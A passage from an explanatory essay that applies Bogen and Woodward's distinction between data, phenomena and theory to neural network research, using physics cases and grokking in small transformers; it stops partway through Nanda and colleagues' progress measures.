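# Robust phenomena established before explanation in neural network research

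## Data, phenomena and the theories that explain them

Much of what researchers know about artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, consists of regularities they measured before anyone could explain them. For example, some networks fit their training examples quickly but become accurate on new examples only much later, and language models predict later words in a text better than earlier ones. Competing explanations often followed, and some have since changed. It therefore matters whether such a regularity depends on its current explanation or can remain an established fact as explanations change. Philosophers of science took up the general form of this question well before today's language models existed.

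The vocabulary comes from *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988), which argues against the widely held view that scientific theories explain and predict what scientists observe. *Saving the Phenomena* distinguishes three levels: data, phenomena and explanatory theories. Data are the records an experiment produces, such as thermometer readings, photographs or test scores. Each record results from many causes acting together, most of them peculiar to one laboratory and one piece of equipment. Phenomena are stable, repeatable features of the world that the data are evidence for and that several different procedures can detect. An explanatory theory must show in detail how a phenomenon depends on other factors, and preferably cover a range of phenomena with the same few principles. For example, Maxwell and Boltzmann explained the behaviour of gases by using assumptions about molecular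 velocities and collisions to derive an approximation to the laws relating pressure, volume and temperature. Saying only that gases obey those laws because of the way their molecules interact is true but explains almost nothing.

On this view, theories explain phenomena, and data serve only as evidence. Bogen and Woodward add that scientists can judge whether data are good evidence without being able to explain the data. They accept that if a photograph is evidence for a particle interaction, the interaction must be among the causes of the photograph, but they deny that anyone has to trace the other causes.

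### The melting point of lead

The philosopher Ernest Nagel cited "lead melts at 327 degrees C" as a law about observable things. Bogen and Woodward reply that nobody observes that lead melts at this temperature. In one standard method, the experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin capillary tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and notes the reading when the tube changes colour. The reading varies slightly with the gap between lead and sensor, the purity of the sample and the attention of the observer, so repeated readings scatter even with good equipment.

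Woodward later expressed the inference as a formula, *d* = *M* + *u*, in which each reading *d* is the sum of a fixed value *M* and an error *u*. The experimenter sees only *d* and wants to know *M*. Suppose five readings are 327.1, 327.9, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.5 °C. Their mean is 327.5. The deviations from the mean are −0.4, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.34. Dividing by four (one less than the number of readings) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.29. Dividing that by the square root of five gives the standard error of the mean, about 0.13. The experimenter reports 327.5 ± 0.13 °C as an estimate of *M*, not as a description of any particular reading, and one reading equals 327.5 only by chance. This calculation is routine. *Evaluating uncertainty components*, a guide from NIST, the US national measurement institute, uses the standard deviation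 of the mean of independent observations as an example of evaluating uncertainty.

Bogen and Woodward list the assumptions about *u* needed to infer *M* from the readings. Errors must be as likely to be positive as negative, or the mean will not centre on *M*. They must be independent, or dividing by the square root of five will make the result look more certain than it is. If the errors are also the sum of many small effects of roughly equal size, the readings will be roughly normally distributed, and the experimenter can attach a probability to the interval around the mean. All of this assumes that there is no systematic error. A sensor that always reads 0.3 degrees low would produce the same scatter and the same standard error around the wrong value, and ten thousand more readings from it would not remove the offset.

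These are background assumptions, empirical claims that the inference needs and that could be false. They don't include a theory of why lead melts, so an experimenter could have a mistaken view of metallic crystals, or none, and still get the melting point right. Conversely, a perfect theory of the crystal would not explain why the third reading was 327.4.

A background assumption can still change the published figure. NIST gives the freezing point of one batch of lead (for a pure metal, the same temperature as its melting point) as 327.453 °C on the international temperature scale of 1990 and 327.493 °C on the scale of 1968, each with an uncertainty of at most 0.005 °C. The two figures differ by eight times that uncertainty because metrologists redefined the scale, not because the lead changed. Determining whether a phenomenon survived some change therefore requires separating changes in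 measurement conventions from changes in the phenomenon and changes in its explanation.

### Neutral currents and the test for an artifact

Lead is an easy case because the only difficulty is scatter. Bogen and Woodward's harder example is the 1973 discovery of weak neutral currents. The weak force is one of the four fundamental forces. In the weak interactions physicists already knew, a neutrino strikes a particle in an atomic nucleus and a charged particle called a muon comes out. In a neutral-current interaction, a neutrino comes out instead. Physicists at the European laboratory CERN looked for such events in a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible trails. Neutrinos leave none, so the sign of a neutral current was a spray of tracks from the shattered nucleus with no muon track. Out of about 290,000 photographs, roughly 100 seemed to show this. Another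 group, at the National Accelerator Laboratory (NAL) in the United States, used electronic detectors that produced a very different kind of record. In a crucial run, it counted 8 of about 330 records as evidence for neutral currents.

The figure of 100 is an early one. Haidt's *The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents* (2018) gives final counts of 102 candidates from 83,000 photographs taken with a neutrino beam and 64 from 207,000 taken with an antineutrino beam. These add up to the 166 events that CERN's *Forty years of neutral currents* (2013) reports for July 1973, along with one event of another type, in which the neutrino struck an electron.

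Counting the candidate events was simpler than ruling out neutrons as their source. Neutrinos also hit the magnet and shielding around the chamber and knock out neutrons, and a neutron that enters the chamber and strikes a nucleus produces the same picture as a neutral current. The CERN physicists first hoped to separate the two by position, since neutrons from the front should die out along the length of the chamber while neutrino events should occur evenly throughout. Bogen and Woodward count the even spread of the candidates in favour of the discovery. According to Haidt, this evidence was weaker than it looked, because the argument assumed that neutrinos entered only through the front window. Many passed through the heavy material at the sides, and neutrons from there would also spread evenly.

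The group settled the matter by comparing the number of candidates with the number of neutrons whose origin was visible. Sometimes a neutrino interaction inside the chamber releases a neutron that collides further on, so both events can be seen. The neutrino pictures contained 102 candidates and 15 such pairs, and the antineutrino pictures contained 64 candidates and 12 pairs, giving ratios of about 6.8 and 5.3. A computer simulation of neutrons travelling through the apparatus gave an expected ratio of 0.7 ± 0.3 if neutrons caused all the candidates, so they could account for only about a tenth of them.

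Bogen and Woodward correctly stress that nobody could derive the neutron background from fundamental principles, because the necessary theory of the strong nuclear force was not available. But Haidt's account contains more causal modelling than theirs suggests. The simulation followed neutrons and protons from collision to collision through the surrounding metal, with energies and angles taken from published measurements of colliding protons. The physicists therefore needed detailed knowledge of the apparatus, which they obtained from measurement and used to set a limit for the whole sample. They did not have to explain any individual photograph, or even decide whether it showed a neutron.

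A theory unifying the weak and electromagnetic forces had predicted neutral currents, and theorists persuaded the CERN group to look for them. Neutral currents, unlike the melting point of lead, were therefore explained before they were found. The example supports the narrower point that explaining a phenomenon in advance does not explain the data, and that the evidence can be sound even when the data are unexplained.

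An artifact is an apparent phenomenon that the detection procedure itself produces. In a footnote, Bogen and Woodward write that there is reason to suspect an artifact if only a single, very specialized body of data shows the effect, or if the effect's features vary greatly with the details of the procedure. The experiments at CERN and NAL, which used different instruments with different likely errors, seem to be a model of how to avoid such suspicion.

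The agreement broke down for several months. Woodward (1989), in *Data and Phenomena*, describes how the American group, worried that it was missing muons that escaped at wide angles, moved its rear detector forward and replaced four feet of iron shielding with thirteen inches of steel. The neutral-current signal then disappeared. The group wrote to CERN about this on 13 November 1973, and according to Haidt the prevailing attitude was that CERN must be wrong. But the thinner shield let other particles reach the rear detector, which registered them as muons, so genuine neutral-current events were misclassified as ordinary ones. By February 1974 the group had reversed its conclusion again.

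Treating the artifact test as conclusive would have meant rejecting a real effect in late 1973. When a feature appears under one procedure and disappears under another, at least one of the procedures is at fault, but it takes further work to find out which. CERN did some of that work by using the simulation to predict the chains of collisions that protons of known energy would produce in its own chamber, and then firing such protons into it. The observed chains matched the prediction.

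### Checks that do not explain the data

The proton experiment was a calibration in which the physicists tested the apparatus and their model of it on something whose characteristics they already knew. Bogen and Woodward collect several such checks, as does Woodward at greater length the following year. In another experiment, Ray Davis tried to count neutrinos from the sun by counting the few argon atoms they created in a huge tank of cleaning fluid. Critics worried that he was failing to recover some of the atoms, so he released a known number into the tank, about as many as he expected solar neutrinos to create, and recovered them at the expected rate.

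Davis also had to control confounders, which are other causes that produce the same data as the phenomenon. Cosmic rays create the same kind of argon, so he put the tank a mile underground, where most of them do not reach. He therefore did not have to calculate how much argon they would have produced at the surface. Woodward quotes a physicist from the NAL experiment who made the same point about its original thick shielding, saying that sensible people avoid having to understand what they cannot understand.

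In Woodward's account, a group replicating a result usually builds a better instrument, gets different data, and asks whether the same phenomenon appears, rather than copying the original experiment exactly. A real effect should become easier to detect as the instruments improve. Claimed telepathic effects have instead become harder to detect, which gives critics a reason to doubt them even if they cannot say what went wrong in any particular session.

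Statistical analysis includes the reasoning about lead and also choices about which data to collect. Collisions between neutrinos and electrons would have given the two groups looking for neutral currents cleaner and better understood events, but very few of them. Both groups chose the messier collisions with nuclei because there were enough for a reliable estimate. Data reduction means sorting through a mass of records to find the relevant ones. At CERN, people with little training did part of this work, looking for patterns of tracks without knowing the physics behind them.

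Researchers can even be wrong about how their instrument works. Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber in the early 1950s and thought that electrical repulsion formed the bubbles. Physicists had been using the chambers for several years when the correct account, that the passing particle deposits heat, arrived in 1958. Woodward argues that those physicists still had good grounds for their inferences about particles, because they needed to know that charged particles left tracks but not why.

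Bogen and Woodward conclude from examples like these that the evidence for a phenomenon need not depend on a correct account of the mechanisms that produced the data. Theories of fundamental mechanisms often change drastically, and if the evidence did depend on them, each change would put established phenomena in doubt, which they say seldom happens. They give too little support for "seldom". They argue from a small number of cases, many of them in physics, where instruments and statistical habits were mature. They also make many claims about what theories "typically" explain and what data "typically" are, without a survey of the sciences to support them. Woodward withdrew claims of this sort about what science typically does in a 2011 restatement that also answered critics of the distinction. Without those claims, the argument still shows that scientists can establish phenomena in this way,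 and sometimes demonstrably have, but it doesn't justify assuming that a newly reported phenomenon is independent of its explanation. Whether scientists have established phenomena this way in a given field has to be checked case by case.

### Neural networks in these terms

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a network that receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with parameters set at random. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a number called the loss, changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually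 followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, one quarter gives about 1.39, and one gives zero. Researchers average this loss over many tokens and plot the average against the number of training steps to get a loss curve.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token in the input and pass these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and other components then process each token's list separately. Researchers often use ablation to find out what a head contributes. They disable the head, for instance by setting its output to zero, and see how the model's predictions change.

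One of Bogen and Woodward's examples concerns surgical ablation. Brenda Milner tested patients who had lost part of the frontal lobes to surgery and concluded that the damage impairs the ability to give up an unsuccessful strategy. Hans-Lukas Teuber tested patients with gunshot wounds to the frontal lobes and concluded that the damage impairs a kind of coordination between movement and the senses. It can be clear that something changes after damage even when the function of the missing part is still disputed.

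The three levels apply fairly directly to neural networks. The loss curve of one training run is data. It reflects any general tendency of that kind of network, but also the random seed (which determines the initial parameters), the order of the training examples, and many small decisions in the code. If researchers are measuring, say, the training step at which some ability first appears, each run gives a reading *d*, and the seed and data order contribute to the error *u*. A pattern that recurs across seeds, network sizes and architectures is a candidate phenomenon. An explanatory theory is an account of what in the training process produces the pattern and how the pattern would change if the process were different.

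The assumptions behind the lead calculation hold less well for neural networks. Twenty runs with twenty seeds normally share a dataset, a body of code and a rule for scoring the output. An error in any of these affects all twenty runs, as a faulty thermometer affects every reading, and more runs will shrink the standard error around a wrong value. The formula also assumes one fixed *M*, such as lead's melting point at a given pressure. If three seeds out of five produce a network with some ability and two produce a network without it, the average describes none of the five networks, and the phenomenon, if there is one, is the split between them. Running the same code again with the same seed adds little, since it mostly reproduces the same data.

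Independent procedures are also harder to find. Two transformers of different sizes, trained on similar internet text, have much more in common than a bubble chamber and an electronic detector. Agreement between a loss curve and an ablation experiment may be stronger evidence than agreement between two loss curves, because the likely mistakes differ.

Unlike physicists at CERN, neural network researchers can record every number in the calculation that produces their data, so in principle nothing about its origin is hidden. But a complete record of the billions of multiplications in one run does not show what the pattern depends on, and it does not apply to the next run. By Bogen and Woodward's standard, such a record explains neither the data nor the phenomenon.

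Assessing a claimed phenomenon in a neural network starts with separating what the researchers detected from the name they gave it, since a name often implies an explanation. The next step is to identify the background assumptions that led from the runs to the claim, and whether anyone tested them. The third is to count the procedures that found the effect, treating them as separate only if their likely errors differ. The fourth is to limit the claim to what the evidence covers, since a pattern in small networks trained on arithmetic may not exist in a large language model. The last, if the explanation has changed, is to compare the claim before and after. Sometimes all of it remains, as the tracks in the bubble chamber did after 1958. In other cases researchers keep a narrower claim under the old name, or find that the effect came from how they measured it.

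## Whether detecting a phenomenon already requires theory

Researchers can meaningfully compare a claim before and after its explanation changed only if they can detect the phenomenon without that explanation. Some critics of Bogen and Woodward doubt that such detection is possible, arguing that data never single out one phenomenon, so an investigator has to choose one. Others argue that scientists rely on the theory they are testing when they decide which data to trust. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "theory", which can mean anything from a full explanation to the vocabulary of a report.

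### Patterns and noise

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, starts from the mathematical fact that any set of measurements equals a pattern plus a remainder, whatever pattern is chosen. A weather record can be described as a daily cycle plus noise, an annual cycle plus a different amount of noise, or a very complicated curve that passes through every point with no noise. "Noise" here means only the mismatch between a pattern and the data, so removing experimental errors doesn't reduce the number of patterns.

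Woodward (1989) described detecting a phenomenon as finding a pattern that is fairly simple, stable and recurrent. McAllister replies that for any property of this kind, infinitely many patterns have it. Investigators could rule some out by setting a limit on the noise, but the limit would be their own choice. He concludes that phenomena are whatever patterns an investigator stipulates. With lead, a single melting point is one pattern in the readings. In other patterns the melting point varies, perhaps with some factor nobody has identified, and he thinks these have an equal claim to being phenomena.

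In his 2011 restatement, Woodward replies that the assumptions behind the inference are true or false whatever the investigator prefers. Interests determine which question someone asks, but not the answer. McAllister imagines one scientist studying the near-constancy of lead's melting point and another studying how it depends on air pressure. The two don't disagree, because lead can have one melting point at a given pressure and a slightly different one at another. To find this out, the second scientist has to vary the pressure, because redescribing readings taken at one pressure won't reveal it.

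Whether a training curve appears to show a sudden jump can depend on how researchers smooth it. Suppose they test a network on 100 questions after every 1,000 training steps, and it gets 10, 16, 12, 18, 30, 36, 32 and 38 percent right. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives 13, 14, 15, 24, 33, 34 and 35, which looks like a plateau, a jump and another plateau. Averaging every five neighbouring scores gives 17.2, 22.4, 25.6 and 30.8, which looks like steady improvement. A single step from 14 to 34 fits the eight original scores with a root-mean-square error of about 3.2 points, only slightly better than the best straight line, at about 3.7. With only 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score by about four points, so researchers can't tell from these data which reading is right.

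But the two readings predict different results in further tests. If the researchers saved the network at each of the eight points, they can test each version on 10,000 questions, which reduces the chance error to under half a point. On the straight-line reading, the first version should score about 9 percent and the fourth about 22. On the step reading, both should score about 14. The researchers could also repeat the run and test every 50 steps between steps 4,000 and 5,000, where the straight-line reading predicts a rise of about 4 points and the step reading a rise of about 20. Runs with other seeds would show whether a jump is peculiar to this network. The researchers would have to examine those curves one at a time, because averaging runs that jump at different steps produces a smooth slope that none of the networks followed.

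McAllister anticipates the appeal to more data and answers that a larger data set also contains infinitely many patterns. This is true, but the same problem arises in drawing any conclusion from finite evidence, about theories as much as phenomena, and it doesn't follow that investigators settle the matter by stipulation. One of his examples is the Franck–Hertz experiment of 1914, in which physicists fired electrons through mercury vapour and found that the current rose and fell as they increased the voltage. He says they chose to see evenly spaced peaks where they could have seen a straight line with a lot of noise. But Schindler reports in *Theory-laden experimentation* that other experimenters confirmed the result, with its critical value of 4.9 volts, which would not have happened if the peaks were random noise.

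McAllister's later paper *Model selection and the multiplicity of patterns in empirical data* (2007) argues that statistical methods for picking the single best model fail when a data set gives evidence for several phenomena. This is easy to accept, since a temperature record contains both a daily and an annual cycle. *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (McAllister 2011) goes much further and concludes that every pattern is evidence of a structure in the world, so the world contains all possible structures. If so, the researchers with the eight scores could not be wrong about a jump, yet a larger test might show that they were.

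### Populations, planets and causes

In *Data and Phenomena: A Distinction Reconsidered*, Bruce Glymour (2000) argues that the distinction between data and phenomena is unnecessary because statisticians already distinguish a sample from its population and infer facts about the population from the sample. He argues that if "phenomenon" means a feature of the population, it is a new name for an old idea, and if it means something else, statistical inference can do without it. He also rejects the conclusion that evidence for theories must depend on theory. His objection therefore challenges whether the distinction is new more than whether researchers can detect phenomena before explaining them.

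Apel (2011), in *On the meaning and the epistemological relevance*, replies that phenomena are often not patterns or population statistics. In 1995 the astronomers Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found that the speed of the star 51 Pegasi towards or away from Earth rises and falls regularly. That is a pattern in data, but they discovered the planet whose gravity pulls the star back and forth. Another method would have detected the same planet through different data, and a pulsating star could have produced the same pattern with no planet. Apel thinks no fixed line separates phenomena from theory. Scientists call something a phenomenon when it can serve as evidence for further claims or needs to be explained by them, and when they think they have good reasons to accept it. The planet was a hypothesis until astronomers had ruled out the alternatives. This describes well how scientists use the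 word, although they can also apply it to something that doesn't exist.

Apel adds that a phenomenon can explain some facts about data. Lead's melting point of about 327.5 °C helps explain why a series of readings averaged close to that figure and not 370 °C. As Bogen and Woodward had argued, it still doesn't explain the individual readings.

Michela Massimi defends a Kantian alternative, on which investigators partly constitute phenomena by bringing what they observe under concepts, rather than finding them ready-made in nature. In a 2004 passage quoted in the blog post *50 words for snow constructing phenomena*, she argues that when several causes could have produced the same effect, only a scientific theory of what each cause can do allows us to decide between them. The planet example supports this claim. Astronomers had to know how a pulsating star behaves to rule out pulsation, and how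 gravity works to infer a planet. However, they did not need the theories of planet formation that the discovery went on to test. The theory needed to identify a cause can differ from the theory that explains why the cause exists, and evidence for the first may come from elsewhere.

### Deciding which data to trust

Bogen and Woodward hold that scientists can establish the reliability of data without the theory they are testing. Schindler (2011), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, disputes this with two cases prominent in the literature on the distinction. He argues that in the discovery of magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, which became evidence that the sea floor spreads, scientists ignored data that seemed irrelevant from their theoretical perspective. He also argues that in the discovery of neutral currents, the theory under test was critical to judging which data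 were reliable.

The history at CERN partly supports him. The physicists started taking data in March 1971 and put events without a muon into a class they needed to estimate the neutron background. According to a talk by Haidt (2023), they asked a year later whether neutral currents existed, and realized that any such events must already be in that class. The theory therefore changed what they looked for, but the comparison with neutrons of visible origin convinced them. CERN Courier reports that data supported all the ingredients of the neutron calculation. A physicist who thought the new theory was false could have made the same comparison and found the same excess.

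*Theory-laden experimentation* puts the objection more carefully, arguing that scientists have some reason to trust results that fit a well-supported theory and to search harder for errors in results that don't. Schindler thinks this matters most when two experiments pass the usual checks but conflict. Repeating the experiments may not resolve the conflict. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists repeatedly found mesosomes, folds of membrane inside bacteria, and they didn't conclude until the mid-1970s that their methods of preparing the cells had produced them.

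On this view, a theory suggests where to look for an error but can't determine whether there is one. When a group reported neutrinos travelling faster than light in 2011, most physicists suspected a mistake, because relativity forbids it. The experimenters later found a badly connected cable. Relativity was a good reason to look for a fault, but they could test the cable without assuming relativity.

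Scientists who dismiss a result without finding the error are harder to defend. In 1952 Rosalind Franklin had an X-ray picture of the dry form of DNA that seemed incompatible with a helix, although pictures of the wet form clearly supported one. Francis Crick and James Watson decided that the unfavourable evidence was wrong without having seen it. Schindler defends them because their model had independent support, since it explained the known one-to-one ratios between the chemical bases in DNA. That may justify accepting the model, but it doesn't show that the rejected picture was unreliable, and agreement among the remaining pictures is not agreement among all the evidence.

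### What theory can do without explaining the data

Woodward replies to this kind of objection by separating several roles that theory can play:

- It can motivate a measurement, as the prediction of neutral currents did at CERN.
- It can supply the vocabulary for the result. "Temperature" meant something different to people who thought heat was a fluid.
- It can supply background assumptions, such as how neutrons travel through metal.
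- It can raise confidence in a noisy result. In 1983 two experiments put the mass of a new particle, the W boson, at 81 and 80 GeV/c², with errors of five units or more, and agreement with the predicted 82 helped convince physicists.
- It can explain the data, by showing in detail why the instruments produced these particular records.

Woodward claims only that scientists don't need to explain the data. Most of Schindler's cases are compatible with this claim, but they count against the stronger claim that the theory being tested plays no part in judging data.

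Theory can also play one of the permitted roles in a circular way. In 1919 British astronomers measured how much the sun bends passing starlight, with one team on the island of Principe under Arthur Eddington and another at Sobral in Brazil. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arcseconds and Newton's 0.87. Schindler gives the results as follows:

| Telescope | Deflection (arcseconds) |
|---|---|
| Sobral, four-inch | 1.98 ± 0.12 |
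| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 |

The astronomers discounted the 0.93 result because they suspected that the sun's heat on a mirror had changed the scale of the pictures. The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour objected that the Principe pictures were even worse. The historian Daniel Kennefick replied that Frank Dyson, who was moderately sceptical of Einstein, had probably overseen the Sobral analysis. Kennefick added that the discounted pictures give about 1.56 if the heat only blurred them. A reanalysis in 1979 got 1.55 ± 0.34, but Schindler points out that it apparently assumed the scale had not changed, which was the question at issue.

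Excluding the low value was circular if the astronomers rejected it because it disagreed with Einstein and then used the remaining results to confirm him, but legitimate if they applied the same standard of picture quality to every telescope. That standard might have excluded the Principe results as well. The result from the four-inch telescope would remain, and it exceeds Newton's value by about nine times its stated error and Einstein's by about twice that error. The evidence that starlight bends by much more than Newton's amount therefore didn't depend on the disputed choice, though the evidence that it bends by exactly Einstein's amount was weaker.

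Robert Millikan faced the same problem with individual readings. He measured the electron's charge by timing charged oil drops as they fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. He thought every charge was a whole multiple of one smallest charge, while Felix Ehrenhaft in Vienna reported smaller charges. Millikan's 1913 paper uses 58 drops, but his notebooks record many more. Leaving out a drop because air currents disturbed it is ordinary data reduction, but leaving it out because its charge was not a whole multiple would be circular, since this rule would yield whole multiples even if charge came in any amount. The philosopher and historian Allan Franklin later recalculated many of the missing drops and found that they would have changed Millikan's value very little. Recalculating is more useful than arguing about Millikan's motives because it shows how much the result depended on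 the selection.

### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, reported a new radiation, which he called N-rays. They appeared to make a small spark or a faintly glowing screen slightly brighter in a dark room. Many other French scientists saw the effect, but several well-known physicists abroad could not. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory, where Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays and reading off the positions where they were strongest. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot went on reporting the same positions.

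Some observers of N-rays used sparks and others used glowing screens, but all of them had to judge a tiny change in brightness while knowing where it should occur. Both procedures therefore assumed that the observer's expectations did not affect the judgement. When this assumption is false, errors move readings towards the expected result, and more observers only make it look better established. Replication alone would thus have been a misleading reason to accept N-rays, and so would counting sparks and screens as independent procedures. Wood could test the assumption about expectations without a theory of N-rays and without explaining why a particular observer saw a particular flicker.

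Bogen and Woodward's account needs to be able to give this diagnosis, and it can, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right test in time. The case is more awkward for McAllister, because Blondlot's readings did contain a pattern and Blondlot chose to study it. McAllister could say that the phenomenon was one of human perception and not of radiation, but Wood had to discover that, and no one could have settled it by stipulation.

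### Models inferred directly from data

Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025), in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning undermines the claim that theories connect to data only through phenomena. Scientists now infer models directly from data and test them directly on new data. In one example, a network trained on lung scans learned to distinguish malignant from benign nodules. It still could when both groups had the same range of sizes, so it must have been using something other than size, such as texture or shape. In another, an algorithm inferred causal relations between genetic changes in tumours, and the researchers used these relations to divide breast cancers into five subgroups. Norelli and colleagues count such models as low-level theories because the models represent, generalize and, to some extent, explain. They admit that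 this is hardest to show for the scan network, because its workings are difficult to interpret.

The examples count against a strict ban on inferring theories from data or predicting data from theories, but they have much less to do with how scientists detect phenomena. The claim that malignancy is associated with something besides size is about nodules in general, so it is itself a candidate phenomenon, and matching the sizes controls for a confounder. Artifacts also remain a concern. If most of the malignant scans had come from one hospital, the network might have learned to recognize that hospital's scanner, and it would still have predicted well on new scans from the same source. In research on neural networks themselves, the trained network is usually the object of study, not a theory of something else.

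### Theory in the vocabulary and in the detector

Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that building a machine learning model doesn't require theory from the field where scientists will apply it, but using the model does. They count a field's assumptions and vocabulary as theory, along with its explanatory models, and by that definition nearly every reported result involves theory. The blog post *More on phenomena* objects to a still broader definition, which counts even the ability to see motion as a theory. If everything is theory, the post argues, calling an observation theory-dependent conveys nothing. To decide whether a phenomenon survives a change of explanation, the useful question is which theory the result depends on and what would happen to the result if that theory were false.

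Sometimes only the name of a phenomenon depends on theory. Franck and Hertz interpreted 4.9 volts as the ionization potential of mercury, the voltage at which an electron gains enough energy to knock another electron out of the atom. Schindler describes how this conflicted with Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which put ionization at about 10.5 volts. Bohr suggested that 4.9 volts was enough only to raise an electron to a higher energy state within the atom, and by 1917 experimenters had confirmed ionization at about 10.4 volts. Someone who defined the phenomenon as ionization at 4.9 volts would have to say that it turned out not to exist, while someone who defined it as the regular rise and fall of the current could say that only its interpretation changed. The name "in-context learning" carries a similar risk, because researchers measure a model's improving predictions, and whether the model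 learns in any further sense is a separate question.

Theory built into the detector is harder to remove, because it affects which results researchers can get. CERN's original classes did not include neutral currents, so the physicists could photograph them and file them as background. A detector can also produce what its designers expect. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. It will return such a combination whether or not the model works that way, so the result alone does not show that the model does. Researchers also need to try the method on networks in which they have planted known features, much as Davis released a known number of argon atoms into his tank, and on networks where they have good reason to expect none.

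## Grokking, or generalization long after the training data are fitted

Researchers can detect grokking without a theory of what happens inside a network, by tracking accuracy on the training examples and on examples held out of training over the course of a training run. In grokking, training accuracy rises early and held-out accuracy rises much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many steps.

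Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the effect in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic. Much of it was modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. Their main example was division modulo 97, where *x*/*y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. Since *y* cannot be zero, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on a random half of the table and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations.

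Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations stayed near chance, about 1 percent, until roughly 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The held-out loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before it fell, and such a rise would ordinarily be a good reason to stop training. The word "grokking" comes from science fiction, where it means understanding something completely, but the curves don't show that the network understood the equations completely.

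In this run, at least, the delay before the improvement is much better established than the suddenness that Power and colleagues describe. By their figures, the delay lasted about 100,000 steps and the rise about 900,000. The rise looks steep because the graph has a logarithmic axis.

The delay depends on how much of the table the network trains on. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on about 25 to 30 percent of the equations and found that each percentage point they removed raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Removing five points would therefore multiply that time by five to eight. With larger training sets, the two curves moved closer together. For one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps even when it trained on 95 percent of the table.

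### The gap in other networks

Other groups soon found the same gap. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. With each of five random seeds, the network fitted the training pairs early but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). They got similar results with other depths and prime numbers. According to *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Andrey Gromov found the gap in two-layer fully connected networks, which have no attention heads.

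Bertolotti and Cazzola's *A Survey on Grokking* (2026) lists reports of grokking in transformers and in fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it outside neural networks. Architectures this different are unlikely to share a design quirk that causes the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

The list is still less varied than it looks, because modular addition accounts for 19 of its entries, far more than any other task. Bertolotti and Cazzola searched for papers that cite Power and colleagues and have "grokking" in the title or abstract, and researchers who looked for the delay and didn't find it are less likely to have written such papers. Ootani (2026) writes in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* that researchers usually report grokking from single training runs. That criticism doesn't apply to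 Nanda and colleagues, or to Power and colleagues, who repeated their experiments with three or seven seeds, but it may apply to much of the later literature.

### How one network adds

Nanda and colleagues also worked out how their trained network adds. It places each number on a circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*. Here *w* is 2π*k*/*P*, *P* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number that they call a frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn makes no difference, just as modular addition ignores multiples of *P*. The network gets the combined angle from identities such as

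cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

It then scores each candidate answer *c* by summing cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over several frequencies *w*. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the basic angle is 360/5 = 72 degrees. The candidate 0 leaves a difference of 7, and 7 × 72 = 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees. The cosine of 144 degrees is −0.81. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

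| Candidate *c* | Cosine, *k* = 1 | Cosine, *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The right answer, 2, scores highest with either frequency alone, but by a wider margin with both. The wider margin matters more with 113 candidates, because at frequency 1 the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

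They checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. When they removed the directions carrying the five frequencies from the layer before the output, the loss rose from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among 113 answers. This is strong evidence about how the finished network adds, but it doesn't explain why the network took 10,000 epochs to generalize.

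To study the delay, they tracked two measures throughout training, both based on the five frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the scores that belong to those frequencies, which showed how well the cosine method alone would do. For the excluded loss, they removed those parts and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal has little effect if the network has memorized the pairs, but it raises the loss if the network depends on the cosine method.

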